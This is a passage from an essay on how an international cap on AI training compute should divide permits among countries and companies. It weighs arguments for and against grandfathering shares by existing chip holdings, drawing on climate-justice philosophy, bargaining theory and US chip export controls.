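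The reply to the slavery example is that most cases are less clear. When several divisions are just, as in the range from 4 to 20 permits, expectations can still help choose among them. *The Weight of Legitimate Expectations in a Just Climate Transition* also defends the concept against the charge that it is confused, by clarifying its meaning and moral grounds. These replies give expectations a much smaller role than the defence of a matching share requires.

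In his doctoral thesis, *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, Green (2019) reviews theories based on property, efficiency, legitimate expectations and justice. He finds that they tend towards extremes, either protecting existing holders fully or leaving them to bear every loss. Under his alternative, Adaptive Responsibility Theory, a government weighs reasons of wellbeing and fairness. Each reason can be strong or weak, and can favour either protecting the existing position or reforming it. He gives a central role to policies that provide people with the time and abilities they need to adapt.

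Applying this approach to the company with 10,000 chips would mean asking who is actually hurt. An engineer who has moved her family to a remote data centre may need help finding other work, whereas a pension fund with a small stake in the company may barely be affected. Fairness might count against the company if it had profited from imposing risks on others, and in its favour if officials had misled it. How long the help should last would depend on how long adaptation takes. If the rough estimate of a five-year working life for AI chips is right, the company will have replaced most of its hardware before its ten-year electricity contract runs out.

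## Four other defenses: first use, transition costs, luck and bargaining power

A chip owner who stops appealing to expectations can still ask for a large share of the cap. The owner could claim first use, having trained large models before most others started. The owner could also argue that heavy users lose more than light users when everyone has to come down to a similar level. The owner may also plead bad luck, having built a business on something that later turned out to be dangerous. And a government whose companies own most of the world's chips can refuse to sign a treaty that ignores their holdings.

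Philosophers developed the moral arguments for grandfathering in their work on greenhouse gas emissions. As late as 2009, Simon Caney, who writes on climate justice, said he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it.

### First use of a commons

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people could come to own land by working it. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, starts from a simplified version of Locke's story. Some people fence off parts of an unused commons and farm them. They must leave "enough and as good" for others, so that nobody ends up worse off, and they may not take more land than they can put to good use. Some take large plots, some small ones, and some prefer to work for wages. The fencing stops when one more fence would make somebody worse off. Bovens doesn't think the resulting inequality makes the outcome unfair.

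He then tells the same story about the atmosphere, which can absorb a limited amount of greenhouse gas without harm to the climate. Before the industrial revolution, people used hardly any of this capacity. Factory owners then began to use it in different amounts, and at first nobody suffered. When the spare capacity ran out, the commons should have closed, so that existing users kept their levels and newcomers had to buy rights from them. Bovens calls the argument in this raw form "problematic if not forthright laughable", but he thinks anyone who finds the story about land appealing needs a reason to reject it for air.

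One candidate is that nobody can fence off the atmosphere. Bovens compares it to a lake where fishers roam freely, and thinks quotas based on each fisher's past use can replace plots. Another is that people noticed the overuse too late. He imagines fruit growers who discover that their orchards draw on a water source too small for all of them. They would have to cut back, and the richest might have to do so most. But he doubts that every neighbor, fruit grower or not, would now be entitled to an equal share of the water.

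Another difference is that overfishing hurts other fishers, whereas a factory's emissions mainly hurt third parties, such as the people of Tuvalu, whose islands may flood. Bovens replies with the example of farms that take up land people in a nearby city need for recreation. He says the authorities might forbid new farms but would leave the existing ones alone.

Even so, Bovens accepts severe limits. If Americans emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians when emissions were still harmless, he says, fixing that ratio forever would border on "moral madness". He explains why with an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Several people own wells in a region that turns to desert, and all the wells but one run dry. Nozick thinks the owner of the last well may not charge whatever he likes if it survived only by luck, though perhaps he may if he looked after it better than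 the others looked after theirs.

Bovens infers that owners must keep meeting Locke's conditions to some degree after they acquire their property. Small lapses don't matter, so a homeowner may leave a house empty for a while. But owners can lose their rights through serious lapses, and a lapse on one condition makes the other stricter. During a severe housing shortage, for instance, even a short vacancy counts against the owner. Credit for good management also fades over the generations, and Bovens doubts that the well owner's heir could still claim it if he spent his time surfing in Malibu.

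Past use should therefore count for less when the people excluded lose more. If a crowded lake closes to new boats, a newcomer can take up another hobby or drive to another lake. But a country shut out of industry stays poor in almost every respect and can hardly earn the money to buy permits. So Bovens lets past use set only the starting point for emissions shares. He weighs it against the harm done by later overuse, the claims of equality and subsistence, the room poor countries need to develop, and waste. He expects shares to start "unashamedly unequal" and converge steadily.

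Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, objects to the right to make the first claim. The right is attractive because everybody holds it equally, but later generations find nothing left to claim, so what they get depends on what they inherit, for which they deserve no credit. Knight also doubts that emitting carbon is the sort of act that could earn anyone a right. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, answers that this last point caricatures Bovens, who wanted respect for productive investment and treated emissions as a by-product. That seems fair to Bovens, but it doesn't answer the objection about later generations, which Kamminga accepts.

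The argument can be applied to compute if one thinks of the amount of training the world can safely tolerate as a common capacity, like the atmosphere's. Chips are manufactured rather than taken from a commons, but the cap limits training. While training was harmless, early developers plausibly left enough for everyone else. If the danger now falls on the general public, they are in the position of the farmers near the city.

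Dates are a bigger problem. Bovens gives weight only to use from before the limit was passed, whether or not anyone knew about the limit at the time. For emissions, he supposes that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. Compute grows too fast to assume the same. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, and training passed the safe level three years before the baseline date, at least seven eighths of the chips counted on that date were added after training passed that level. A rule faithful to Bovens would use the distribution of chips from when the limit was passed. The American share might be much the same, but a company that had bought most of its chips since then would get little. Negotiators would also have to agree on when training became too dangerous, which experts dispute.

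How quickly the advantage should fade depends on whether being excluded from training is more like being denied a boat license or being shut out of industry. A country that can cheaply rent models trained elsewhere may lose little. If it needs its own models to run its industries or defend itself, it loses far more, so first users have a weaker claim.

### Creating the resource

Kamminga wants to defend grandfathering without a rule of first come, first served. He rejects an assumption that Bovens shares with his critics, that fossil fuels and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions were always there as common goods for humanity to divide. In biblical times people used oil for things like perfume and ink, and it became a major energy source only after inventors developed drilling and the combustion engine. Kamminga takes his history largely from the American writer Michael Novak, who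 credits these advances to Western institutions, above all British and American ones. In 1809, for example, a man outside Philadelphia worked out how to ignite anthracite coal, and in 1859 drillers sank the first oil well at Titusville, Pennsylvania.

Kamminga, following the social scientist Olivier Godard, makes the parallel claim that the atmosphere's ability to absorb greenhouse gases became a useful resource only when industry created a need for it. So the West did not take a common resource before others could, because no such resource existed before industry. On Kamminga's view, which he calls resources grandfathering, societies that created fossil resources are entitled to go on using them. Western countries qualify, but China, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates do not, however much they emit. Like Bovens, he treats this entitlement as a starting point, and he adds duties to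 avoid harming others and to pay according to one's means.

An obvious objection is that an American driver today did no more to invent oil drilling than an Indian driver did. Kamminga gives the communitarian answer that inventors succeed only within a culture and institutions that support them, so their society shares the credit. But societies borrow from one another, and he concedes that the Islamic world influenced European science and technology in the Middle Ages. He says this would at most slightly widen the group that is owed something. Another objection is that buyers have already paid for Western inventions. He replies that payment cannot cancel the moral value of the original creativity. But if that value were enough to ground a claim, almost everyone who buys a new technology would still owe something after paying for it.

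AI chips are even more clearly a created resource than oil, since none existed until people designed and built them. But Kamminga's argument supports those who make chips, while a matching share rewards those who hold them. A Gulf state that buys 100,000 H100s with its oil revenue is, like Qatar in his account, a heavy user of something that others invented. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures chips, would have a strong claim even if it kept very few. The United States would still do well because of Nvidia, but an American cloud company that had only bought its chips would not.

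The cloud company did contribute, because its orders financed the factories and the next generation of chips. But countries that bought Western engines and drilling equipment also helped finance Western industry, and Kamminga gives them no share for it. The company would need a different theory that credits investors as well as inventors, which would lead back to Bovens's argument.

Even chip makers may not be entitled to a larger training quota for having created a resource. Suppose a chemist invents a pesticide, and the government later restricts spraying because it harms people nearby. She may deserve her profits from the patent, but it is hard to see why she should be allowed to spray more on her farm than her neighbor can on his.

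### What heavy users lose

Knight thinks that if past emissions matter at all, they matter because of what cuts would do to people. He defends moderate grandfathering, under which other considerations can outweigh a history of high emissions.

Knight rejects a simple form of the argument, which holds that each tonne of cuts hurts a heavy emitter more than a light one. Heavy emitters usually have easy savings available that light emitters have already made. The claim would also justify more than preserving existing shares. Suppose one person emits 6 tonnes and another 3, and their total must fall to 6. Proportional cuts would leave them with 4 and 2. If each tonne of cuts hurt the heavy emitter more, it would be better to take even more from the light one, leaving the heavy emitter with a larger share of the total than before.

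Knight therefore starts with no emissions allocated and asks who benefits more from each tonne handed out. Suppose the two may emit 5 tonnes in total, and each has already been given 2. Without the last tonne, the heavy emitter has to cut from 6 tonnes to 2, a reduction of two thirds, while the light emitter has to cut from 3 to 2, a reduction of one third. If the two were equally well off to begin with, the last tonne probably benefits the heavy emitter more.

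In a second article, *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2013), Knight discusses two equally rich agents, High and Low, who emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their combined emissions to 10. He suggests allowances of 6 and 4 instead of 5 and 5. The same numbers work for two rich countries that use 10 and 5 units of compute for training. Knight gives no formula for their losses, so the table uses an assumed one. Each country's loss in points is the square of the percentage of training it gives up, divided by 100, which makes deep cuts hurt much more than shallow ones.

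| Rule | High gets | Low gets | High's cut | Low's cut | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 25 |
| Moderate grandfathering | 6 | 4 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Matching share | 6.7 | 3.3 | 33% | 33% | 22 |

On this assumption, the best division is 6 and 4. Some grandfathering helps, but a full matching share gives High too much. This result depends on the formula. If losses rose with the square of the *units* given up, the best division would be 7.5 and 2.5, which favors High even more than a matching share does. Heavy users have easy savings available, which is a reason to doubt this version, but only measuring the losses would settle the question.

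Knight also applies the argument to real countries. In 2009 Australia emitted 18.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and Germany 9, although people in both were about equally well off. A limit of 6 tonnes per person would cut Australia's emissions by 67 percent and Germany's by 33 percent. Knight suggests 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany. He gives the German cut as 44 percent, but going from 9 tonnes to 4 is a cut of 56 percent, the same as Australia's, so the rule he presents as moderate is proportional for these two countries.

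Knight's argument gives rich countries much less support against poor ones, because a tonne of emissions usually does more good for a poor person. He also assumes that poor countries will first receive whatever they need for their development, so past emissions matter mainly for dividing the rest among rich countries. In the worked example with 100 training permits, this might mean setting aside 60 for poorer countries and using past training to help divide the other 40, so the United States could not get 75.

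Knight also discusses an objection from the philosopher Axel Gosseries, that people who profit from an obviously illegitimate arrangement should not receive compensation when it ends. If an employer stops discriminating against women, for example, men can't demand that women compensate them for the promotions they will now miss. Knight agrees, but points out that some men lose more than others, and those who lose least could compensate those who lose most. On this model, a heavy user of compute would get its extra permits from other large users, and late entrants would give up nothing.

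A critic might also worry that extra permits keep heavy users dependent on what they are supposed to give up. Knight answers that someone has to bear the cuts in the meantime, and that they will hurt some people more than others. This is a good reason for temporary help but a poor one for a permanent share, because with time a country can build railways and a developer can learn to train models with less compute.

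Knight's argument is hard to apply to firms because he measures losses in people's welfare, not money. He notes that a person can lose money without losing welfare if she doesn't miss it. A company has no welfare of its own, so it would have to show which people suffer when it loses training capacity. Its customers can go on using existing models, since a training cap doesn't restrict inference. Some employees may lose their jobs, but many shareholders would hardly notice the loss. None of these losses closely resembles Knight's example of someone who can't get to work without a car.

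The company might say that its next model would have helped doctors find new treatments. If so, the loss could be very large, but it would fall on patients everywhere. That loss would be a reason to give permits to whoever can train the most useful medical model, which may not be the company with the most chips.

Choice also matters to Knight's argument, which he wants to appeal to egalitarians. Some egalitarians deny compensation to people who deliberately acquire expensive tastes, like Louis in Ronald Dworkin's example. Knight replies that most high emitters are unlike Louis, because upbringing and the layout of their towns shaped their habits. A company that deliberately bought 10,000 chips is more like Louis. The people of a country whose economy has come to depend on training are more like Knight's emitters, so his argument works better for national shares than for corporate ones.

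### Bad luck and time to adapt

Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, thinks Bovens's argument fails but keeps his idea that grandfathering could be temporary. In a passage that Kamminga quotes, Schuessler compares the atmosphere's capacity to a cake, because for practical purposes it doesn't renew itself. Someone who has already eaten a fair share while others were just starting has no claim to a larger piece of what remains, or to go on eating at the same relative speed. Bovens supposes that poor countries' need for growth only softens the Lockean argument, but Schuessler thinks it "strikes at its roots", because a country can hardly provide for its citizens' welfare without the opportunity to grow.

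The cake objection is weaker for compute because a yearly training cap renews, so training in 2026 uses up none of the allowance for 2030. Early developers do keep the models, experience and income they gained, which gives them an advantage, but they haven't used up anyone else's allowance. The objection about growth still applies in full if training turns out to matter for a country's development, and has little force if rented models are good enough.

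Schuessler's own defense relies on brute bad luck, meaning misfortune that doesn't come from a gamble one chose to take. Around 1990, people in industrialized countries learned that their way of life was changing the climate, when their economies already depended heavily on fossil fuels. He argues that they suddenly had to make massive changes through no fault of their own. He thinks relatively affluent people should get time to adapt to such a shock, but not compensation for it. So he would let industrialized countries make successive proportional cuts from their emissions in a reference year such as 1990. According to Kamminga, Schuessler expects this protection to become less necessary over time, and combines it with a guarantee of basic resources and opportunities for everyone.

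A late entrant could object that it was unlucky too. A country might have saved for ten years to build its first large data center, only for the cap to take effect a month before its chips arrive. On Schuessler's account, existing users differ because they have to change how they already live and work, while the late entrant carries on as before. This supports giving existing users extra time, but it doesn't explain why the late entrant should wait longer than they need to adapt. The guarantee of basic opportunities might also entitle the late entrant to some permits from the first day.

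The luck defense is also weaker for companies than for citizens. Someone born in 1960 into a town without buses never chose to depend on petrol. A company that buys chips is investing, and investors know they may lose money, including through new laws. Whether a cap would be a risk they accepted or bad luck depends on what they could have known when they bought the chips.

Even if a cap did come as a shock, chip owners would need less time to adjust than households did. On the rough estimate that chips break after five years, a company with 10,000 chips of evenly spread ages would lose about 2,000 in the first year. If its allowance fell by 10 percent a year, it would be allowed to train with 9,000 chips after one year, 8,100 after two and about 5,900 after five. It could meet the first cut by replacing only half of the chips that fail, without switching off any working chips. Power stations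 and suburbs last for decades, so a comparable schedule for emissions has to be much slower.

A gradual schedule makes sense only if the world can safely wait. If states adopt a cap because the present level of training is already too dangerous, they can't let everybody continue at nearly that level for several years. They could still ease the transition for existing users by cutting total training immediately and temporarily giving those users a larger share of the reduced total. Other users would get fewer permits during those years, but the public would face no extra danger.

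### Bargaining power

The three moral defenses support at most a modest or temporary advantage for chip owners. A government that wants more can refuse to sign the treaty. If the United States stayed out, roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power would be outside the cap, and limiting the other quarter might achieve very little. Knight calls the corresponding argument about emissions the realist justification. Large emitters won't join a climate agreement that ignores their interests, so other countries should accept some grandfathering to prevent worse harm.

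Bargaining power is a reason to offer the United States a good deal, but not necessarily a matching share. A government compares a treaty with what it expects to happen without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington values the world without a treaty at 60 points, each permit at 1 point and the treaty's added safety at 40. It would then sign if it got more than 20 permits. If it saw little danger and valued the added safety at only 5, it would hold out for more than 55. The number of chips it owns affects these figures but doesn't determine them. The example also implies, unpleasantly, that the government least worried about AI can demand the most.

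Views differ on which side needs the deal more. Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects China to see an advantage in an enforced tie, because China is currently losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself as losing. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and lists many technologies in which China is ahead, including industrial and humanoid robots. One of the plan's creators replied that whichever side is falling behind will generally have more reason to want an agreement. If so, a country's bargaining power could change considerably during negotiations, even if nobody bought a chip.

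Negotiators who can't agree on the merits sometimes settle on an option that stands out, such as an equal split or a river as a border. Game theorists call such an option a focal point or Schelling point. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* finds no focal point for Plan A's robot caps, where Washington would apparently oppose using existing numbers because China is ahead. The next table compares that case with chips. The chip figures come from the earlier worked example, and the robot holdings are invented.

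| Good under the cap | Country | Share by existing holdings | Share by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | United States | 75 | 4 |
| Chips | China | 15 | 17 |
| Robots | United States | 10 | 4 |
| Robots | China | 50 | 17 |

The United States has an easy choice on chips, but not on robots. China would lose two thirds of its share of robots if caps were based on population instead of existing holdings, so it has a strong reason to defend grandfathering. Neither rule suits the United States. Existing holdings would give it a fifth of China's share. Population would give it slightly less than a quarter of China's share, but would cut its own share from 10% to 4%. It might instead propose equal national caps, or caps proportional to the size of each economy.

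Each government would gain from grandfathering in one of the two goods, so they could agree that the United States keeps its lead in chips and China keeps its lead in robots. "Everyone keeps what they have" might then serve as a focal point for both goods together, though it doesn't for either alone. The reviewer's suggestion to leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two would make this trade harder. He has practical reasons, including likely disputes over what counts as a robot, and he is unsure whether an international deal on robots is worth pursuing at all. The trade would also favor the two largest powers at everyone else's expense. With these figures, the rest of the world has 79 percent of the population but would get 10 percent of the chips and 40 percent of the robots.

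### Conceding a share without owing it

Bovens compares purely pragmatic concessions on emissions to negotiating with the Mafia. Nobody considers the terms fair, but they are better than a bloodbath. Knight likewise argues that it may be permissible to pay protection money even though the extortion remains wrong.

The comparison is harsh if a country is merely declining to join a project it doesn't want. Norway did nothing wrong by staying out of the European Union. The comparison fits better if the country's uncapped training endangers people elsewhere, because then its refusal to sign puts them at risk, and it gets the extra permits in exchange for removing that risk.

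We can distinguish a moral claim from bargaining power by imagining a small country that holds 3 percent of the world's chips and can't wreck the treaty by staying out. If existing holdings create a moral claim, this country is entitled to its 3 percent just as the United States is entitled to its 75 percent. If the American share is only a concession to get the United States to join, the small country has nothing to bargain with, and the others owe it no more than they owe a country without chips. An American negotiator who appeals to owners' rights but would ignore the small country's holdings is relying on bargaining power.

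The distinction also affects how large the share should be and how long it should last. When other states concede permits to get a signature, they have reason to concede as few as possible, to offer money or security guarantees instead if they would rather give those, and to reopen the terms when the balance of power changes. A moral claim to a share would not shrink just because its holder had lost bargaining power.

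But constant renegotiation has drawbacks too. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that international agreements are supposed to narrow what governments bargain over. His example is the World Trade Organization's dispute system, which should allow results that the balance of power alone would not. He expects governments to hesitate before signing a deal without such procedures. The plan's creator replied that even case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present situation if research were transparent, and invited better proposals. For training permits, negotiators could fix the conceded shares for a set number of years and state in the treaty that those shares create no claim to the next allocation.

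## The objection that it rewards early appropriation

States can concede extra permits just to get a signature, without believing that the recipient deserves them. Critics of grandfathering mainly attack the stronger claim that a party earns a larger share by having used or bought more in the past. They argue that this rewards early appropriation, because the parties that took the most before there was a limit get the largest shares under it.

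Simon Caney wrote in 2011, in a passage that Knight quotes, that grandfathering "seems perverse" and that considerations of justice give it almost no support. An essay from E-International Relations, which draws on an article Caney published in 2009, adds that countries receive grandfathered rights for free. Suppose a treaty creates 100 training permits worth $1 billion each. The United States would receive $75 billion worth for free with the matching share from the worked example, compared with $4 billion worth with equal per-capita shares.

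Caney's 2009 article separates two complaints about past use. The first is that those who did most to cause a problem should bear more of the burden of solving it, so high past use should shrink a country's future share. The second is that people who have already enjoyed a scarce good can reasonably be asked to make way for those who haven't. For AI, the first complaint depends on whether past training made the world more dangerous, which experts dispute, while the second applies even if past training was harmless.

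### Use that creates no claim

Critics of grandfathering argue that heavy users' past use may have been lawful and harmless, but whatever they used beyond a fair share was available only because others weren't using theirs. Similarly, a student who spreads her books over a whole table in an empty library does nothing wrong, but having used the seats all morning doesn't entitle her to keep most of them when the room fills up.

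Gosseries and Hungerbühler (2006), in *Rule change and intergenerational justice*, ask when people who lose from a new rule should be compensated. They treat grandfathering as compensation in kind, since it exempts the losers from the new rule for a while instead of paying them. Their two tests are whether the losers could have seen the change coming and whether they should have recognized the old rule as obviously unacceptable. If a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, the government could fairly tax pedestrians to compensate drivers, because nobody enjoyed an unfair privilege under the old rule, but it couldn't fairly tax women to compensate men for the end of discrimination against women at work.

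Gosseries and Hungerbühler argue that compensating people is wrong in the second case because nobody should expect compensation for a lost privilege from those it harmed. They reject the explanation that compensation would undo the reform, since paying only those who already relied on the privilege would merely limit or delay it. Their argument matters for a training cap because the total is fixed, so every extra permit for an incumbent leaves fewer for late entrants.

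But the test excludes compensation only in clear cases, where different theories of justice agree that the privilege was undue. A company that bought chips on the open market in 2023 took nothing reserved for others, and many reasonable people saw nothing wrong with the purchase. So the test doesn't rule out compensating chip owners, but it doesn't show that they should get a matching share either.

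Gosseries and Hungerbühler also recognize losses among people who didn't invest. If a government suddenly requires everyone to speak a certain language, people who would have learned it had they known lose something too. Late entrants could lose in the same way. A country that delayed buying chips because it expected better ones later might have bought them at once if it had known that holdings would determine its share. A matching share would compensate existing owners for the cap while imposing a new loss on this country.

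### Equal shares as the alternative

Critics need to define a fair share before they can show that a country used more than its own. For emissions, many define it as an equal amount per person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* traces an influential version of this view to Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, who wrote in 1991 that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is a global common that "should be shared equally on a per capita basis". Dale Jamieson, Steve Vanderheiden and Peter Singer have taken similar positions.

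Supporters of equal shares disagree about how to treat past emissions. Some would subtract a country's past emissions from its quota. Singer and Vanderheiden would ignore them and divide the remaining budget equally, while others would phase in equality over time. Subtraction is harder to defend for compute, because a yearly training cap renews and past training doesn't reduce what is left for others.

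If training endangers everyone, countries under a cap are sharing out the amount of risk that the world has agreed to accept. It is hard to see why an American should have a better claim than a Kenyan to the benefits of imposing that risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to equal shares of emissions. One is that theories of justice usually concern everything a person has, so it is odd to single out one good for equal division. Another is that emissions matter only because of what people do with them. If two people live equally well, one on fossil fuels and the other on solar power, the second has no obvious complaint about emitting less. The same reasoning applies to training AI models. A clinic in Nairobi may need a good diagnostic model, but it hardly matters to the patients whether the training happened in Kenya or Oregon.

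Another objection is that future people would also have equal claims, and dividing a fixed carbon budget among everyone who will ever live would leave each person with almost nothing. A yearly training cap avoids this problem because each year's population can share that year's total.

None of these objections supports grandfathering. If justice concerns what people need from AI, the number of chips a country owns is probably a worse guide than its population. An allocation can even give past use some weight without giving heavy users a large share. Knight imagines dividing 10 tonnes of emissions between a rich country and a poor one. He suggests that the rich country might get 4 tonnes if it has been a heavy emitter and 3 if it has been a light one, with the rest going to the poor country.

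### Missing the date

Two companies order 10,000 chips each. One delivery arrives on December 30 and the other on January 3. If inspectors count holdings on December 31, the first company gets permits for its chips and the second gets none, although they made the same investment.

An arbitrary baseline date is a small problem if holdings count for a short time, but a serious one if they count forever. Many reasonable laws have sharp cutoffs. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election can vote in the next one, but a company that misses the baseline date for a permanent share never gets another chance.

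Moving the date also moves permits between countries. In the worked example, the United States holds 75, China 15 and everyone else 10. If American capacity tripled over one year, Chinese capacity grew by half and everyone else's doubled, a baseline at the end of that year would cut China's share from 15 permits to about 8. Washington would prefer the later date and Beijing the earlier one, and neither date seems fairer.

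Gosseries and Hungerbühler give another reason to limit how long past holdings count. They count losses on investments that people made, or failed to make, before the rule changed. They exclude investments that people would have made afterwards, because compensating for those indefinitely would amount to canceling the new rule. As a company replaced its chips, a permanent matching share would increasingly protect training on chips it bought later, and its original investment can't justify that protection.

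### Grandfathering inside neutral formulas

Grandfathering can also enter an allocation without anyone openly defending it. In 2017, Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues compared countries' climate pledges with five approaches to fairness. Their article suggested that wealthier parties such as the European Union had made more equitable pledges than India and China. Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) criticized the article in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries in Robiou du Pont*.

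Caney, Singer and 15 co-authors collected no new data for this short letter. They traced the result to the formulas. One of the five approaches was plain grandfathering, which would give the European Union four times as much per person as India, and the United States nine times as much. Two others were supposed to represent equality and ability to pay, but both started from existing emissions and moved only gradually to the stated principle. Because global emissions had to fall rapidly during the transition, grandfathering determined the division of nearly half the remaining carbon budget.

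The effect of grandfathering depends heavily on how the yearly total changes over time. Suppose a 40-year plan replaces existing shares with equal shares at a steady pace over the first 20 years. If the yearly total stays constant, grandfathering determines a quarter of everything distributed over the 40 years. If the total falls steadily to zero, grandfathering determines about 42 percent, because most of the distribution happens early. If states instead let the total rise steadily to three times its initial level, as they might with a training cap, grandfathering determines about 17 percent.

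One possible defense of the transition is that countries can't cut their emissions overnight. Kartha and colleagues reply that the 2017 article divided tradable allowances, not physical emissions, so a country that needed more time could buy allowances from others.

Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, reviewed 16 studies that calculate how much each country should contribute. They classified ten as claiming to be neutral and six as open about their ethical assumptions. The ten used grandfathering more often and more centrally than any other approach, but it was much less prominent in the six.

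Dooley and colleagues chose recent and influential studies rather than surveying the whole field, so these numbers don't show how common the practice is overall. The review also isn't independent of the letter, because 16 of its 18 authors signed the letter and the review's claim that some studies grandfather nearly half the carbon budget comes from it.

The critics have since gained some support from the researcher they criticized. Robiou du Pont led a later study that, according to SciTechDaily, found that earlier assessments of countries' climate ambition rewarded high emitters at the expense of the most vulnerable countries. Utrecht University's *Countries’ carbon budget math is broken* describes the proposed remedy of immediately calculating shares from each country's historical contribution and capacity to act. Wealthy, high-emitting countries would face steep cuts at once instead of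 a smooth decline. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, also lists grandfathering among the approaches that don't reflect the equity principles of international law.

Dooley and colleagues go further and argue that combining grandfathering with a guarantee of basic needs produces nonsense, because grandfathering protects the advantages of the rich while the guarantee protects the poor. This is a good objection to averaging the two principles in one index, but negotiators could instead meet poor countries' needs first and let past use influence only how the rest is divided. Dooley and colleagues also call equal per-capita shares inequitable because people have unequal needs, although Singer, a co-author, had defended equal shares in 2002.

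A formula for compute could hide the same choice. Suppose a mediator gives chip holdings and population equal weight and presents the result as a neutral compromise. The United States would get about 40 of the 100 permits, ten times what it would get based on population alone. The extra 36 would come entirely from counting chips, which is the practice in dispute.

### Buyers whom governments kept out

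Some late entrants chose not to buy chips earlier, but others weren't allowed to. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and it would refuse them by default. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. In October 2023 the department restricted those too and extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, largely to stop chips from reaching China through them.

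In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions. About 120 countries in a middle tier, among them India, Poland and Kenya, faced national caps on the chips they could import. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out.

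The Diffusion Rule also let each approved American or allied cloud company place at most 25 percent of its AI compute in middle-tier countries, and at most 7 percent in any one of them. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents could put up to 70,000 in Kenya, and would need 2 million worldwide to put 140,000 there. Like grandfathering, these limits let a host country's capacity grow but kept it behind that of the leading countries.

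In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. The rule therefore probably kept few chips out of the middle tier, although some buyers may have delayed orders. The controls on China have had much longer to affect holdings. The Commerce Department loosened them in January 2026, when it said it would consider licenses case by case for chips such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. One condition was that exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

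Matching shares would treat the effects of these decisions as the buyers' own choices. Suppose that without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought another 10 of the 100 units in the worked example, and that chip factories couldn't have produced more. If 8 of those units would otherwise have gone to American buyers and 2 to everyone else, the United States would have held 67 units, China 25 and everyone else 8, instead of 75, 15 and 10. The United States would receive 8 extra permits because its own government had restricted sales to a competitor.

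The effect of the export controls is hard to measure, because Chinese regulators themselves discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips in 2025, and Chinese companies have also rented machines abroad. Smuggling makes it harder still. If inspectors simply counted chips, a company that had smuggled them in would get permits, while a competitor that had obeyed the controls would get none.

Basing shares on holdings from before October 2022 would remove the effect of the controls, but it would ignore most of today's chips. If the world's stock has doubled every year since, only about a sixteenth of today's capacity existed then. Negotiators could instead adjust the current count for purchases that the controls prevented, but they would have to agree on an estimate of those purchases.

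Dooley and colleagues trace the word "grandfathering" to racist voting laws passed in the United States after the Civil War. These laws typically exempted men from new voting tests if their ancestors had been eligible to vote before the war, when nearly all Black Americans were barred from voting. Dooley and colleagues see a striking parallel with emissions, because in both cases one unjust distribution of rights is used to justify another. The parallel is loose for emissions, since nobody legally barred India from building coal plants. It is closer for chips, because the US government blocked purchases and might then propose to allocate permits by what each country had bought. But the voting laws served racial domination, while the US government defends its export controls as a matter of national security.

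### Whether security reasons change the answer

American officials have argued that advanced chips could help China develop weapons and strengthen its military. Even if they were right, and refusing to sell the chips was justified, this wouldn't show that China should get fewer training permits. A school may rightly keep a child with measles at home, but it shouldn't then lower her grade for poor attendance, because the reason for keeping her home has nothing to do with her grade.

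The reason for the controls might still apply after a treaty. If inspectors couldn't tell whether China was training military models, other states would have grounds to limit its training. But they should justify that limit with evidence about the present risk, and it should end if inspections improve. A permanent share based on past holdings would continue the restriction even after the danger had passed.

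A security reason to withhold permits from China also isn't a reason to give them to the United States. In the example with 10 missing units, negotiators could give those permits to countries that nobody considers a threat, or leave them unused and lower the total. The United States would need a separate argument for receiving 8 of them.

The case for counting the exclusion against a country is even weaker in the middle tier. If the Diffusion Rule had stayed in force, Kenya's holdings would have been low partly because American officials worried that chips might be diverted to China. That worry might reasonably have required Kenya to accept inspections, but it would be much harder to justify giving Kenya a smaller training quota because of what somebody else might have done with its chips.

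So a baseline that reflects exclusion can be fair only if negotiators correct for the exclusion or give a current reason for preserving its effects. Correcting for it doesn't mean giving China or Kenya every permit they might have had without the controls. Nobody knows how many chips they would have bought, and basing permits on hypothetical purchases would reward those who could afford the most.

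### What the replies defend

Chip owners can reply that they didn't take their chips from a common stock, since TSMC and other companies manufactured the chips and the owners paid for them. This defends their title to the chips, so it is a good argument against confiscation. But it doesn't give them a claim to a particular share of the cap, because they didn't create the world's capacity to tolerate dangerous training and can't increase it by buying more chips.

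They could add that early buyers financed supply that everyone now uses, so later buyers get more performance for their money. Unlike the appeal to manufacture, this could support a share of the cap, as a reward for helping others. But early buyers received chips in return and could use them before anyone else. People who bought the first mobile phones also helped make later ones cheaper, and few people would say they should get extra radio spectrum for it.

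Even if early financing deserved a reward, a matching share would distribute it badly. The share depends on chip performance on the baseline date, so a company that spent $100 million on chips in 2025 would probably receive more permits than one that spent the same amount in 2020, although the second took the risk earlier. Some of the oldest chips may have broken by the baseline date and would earn no permits.

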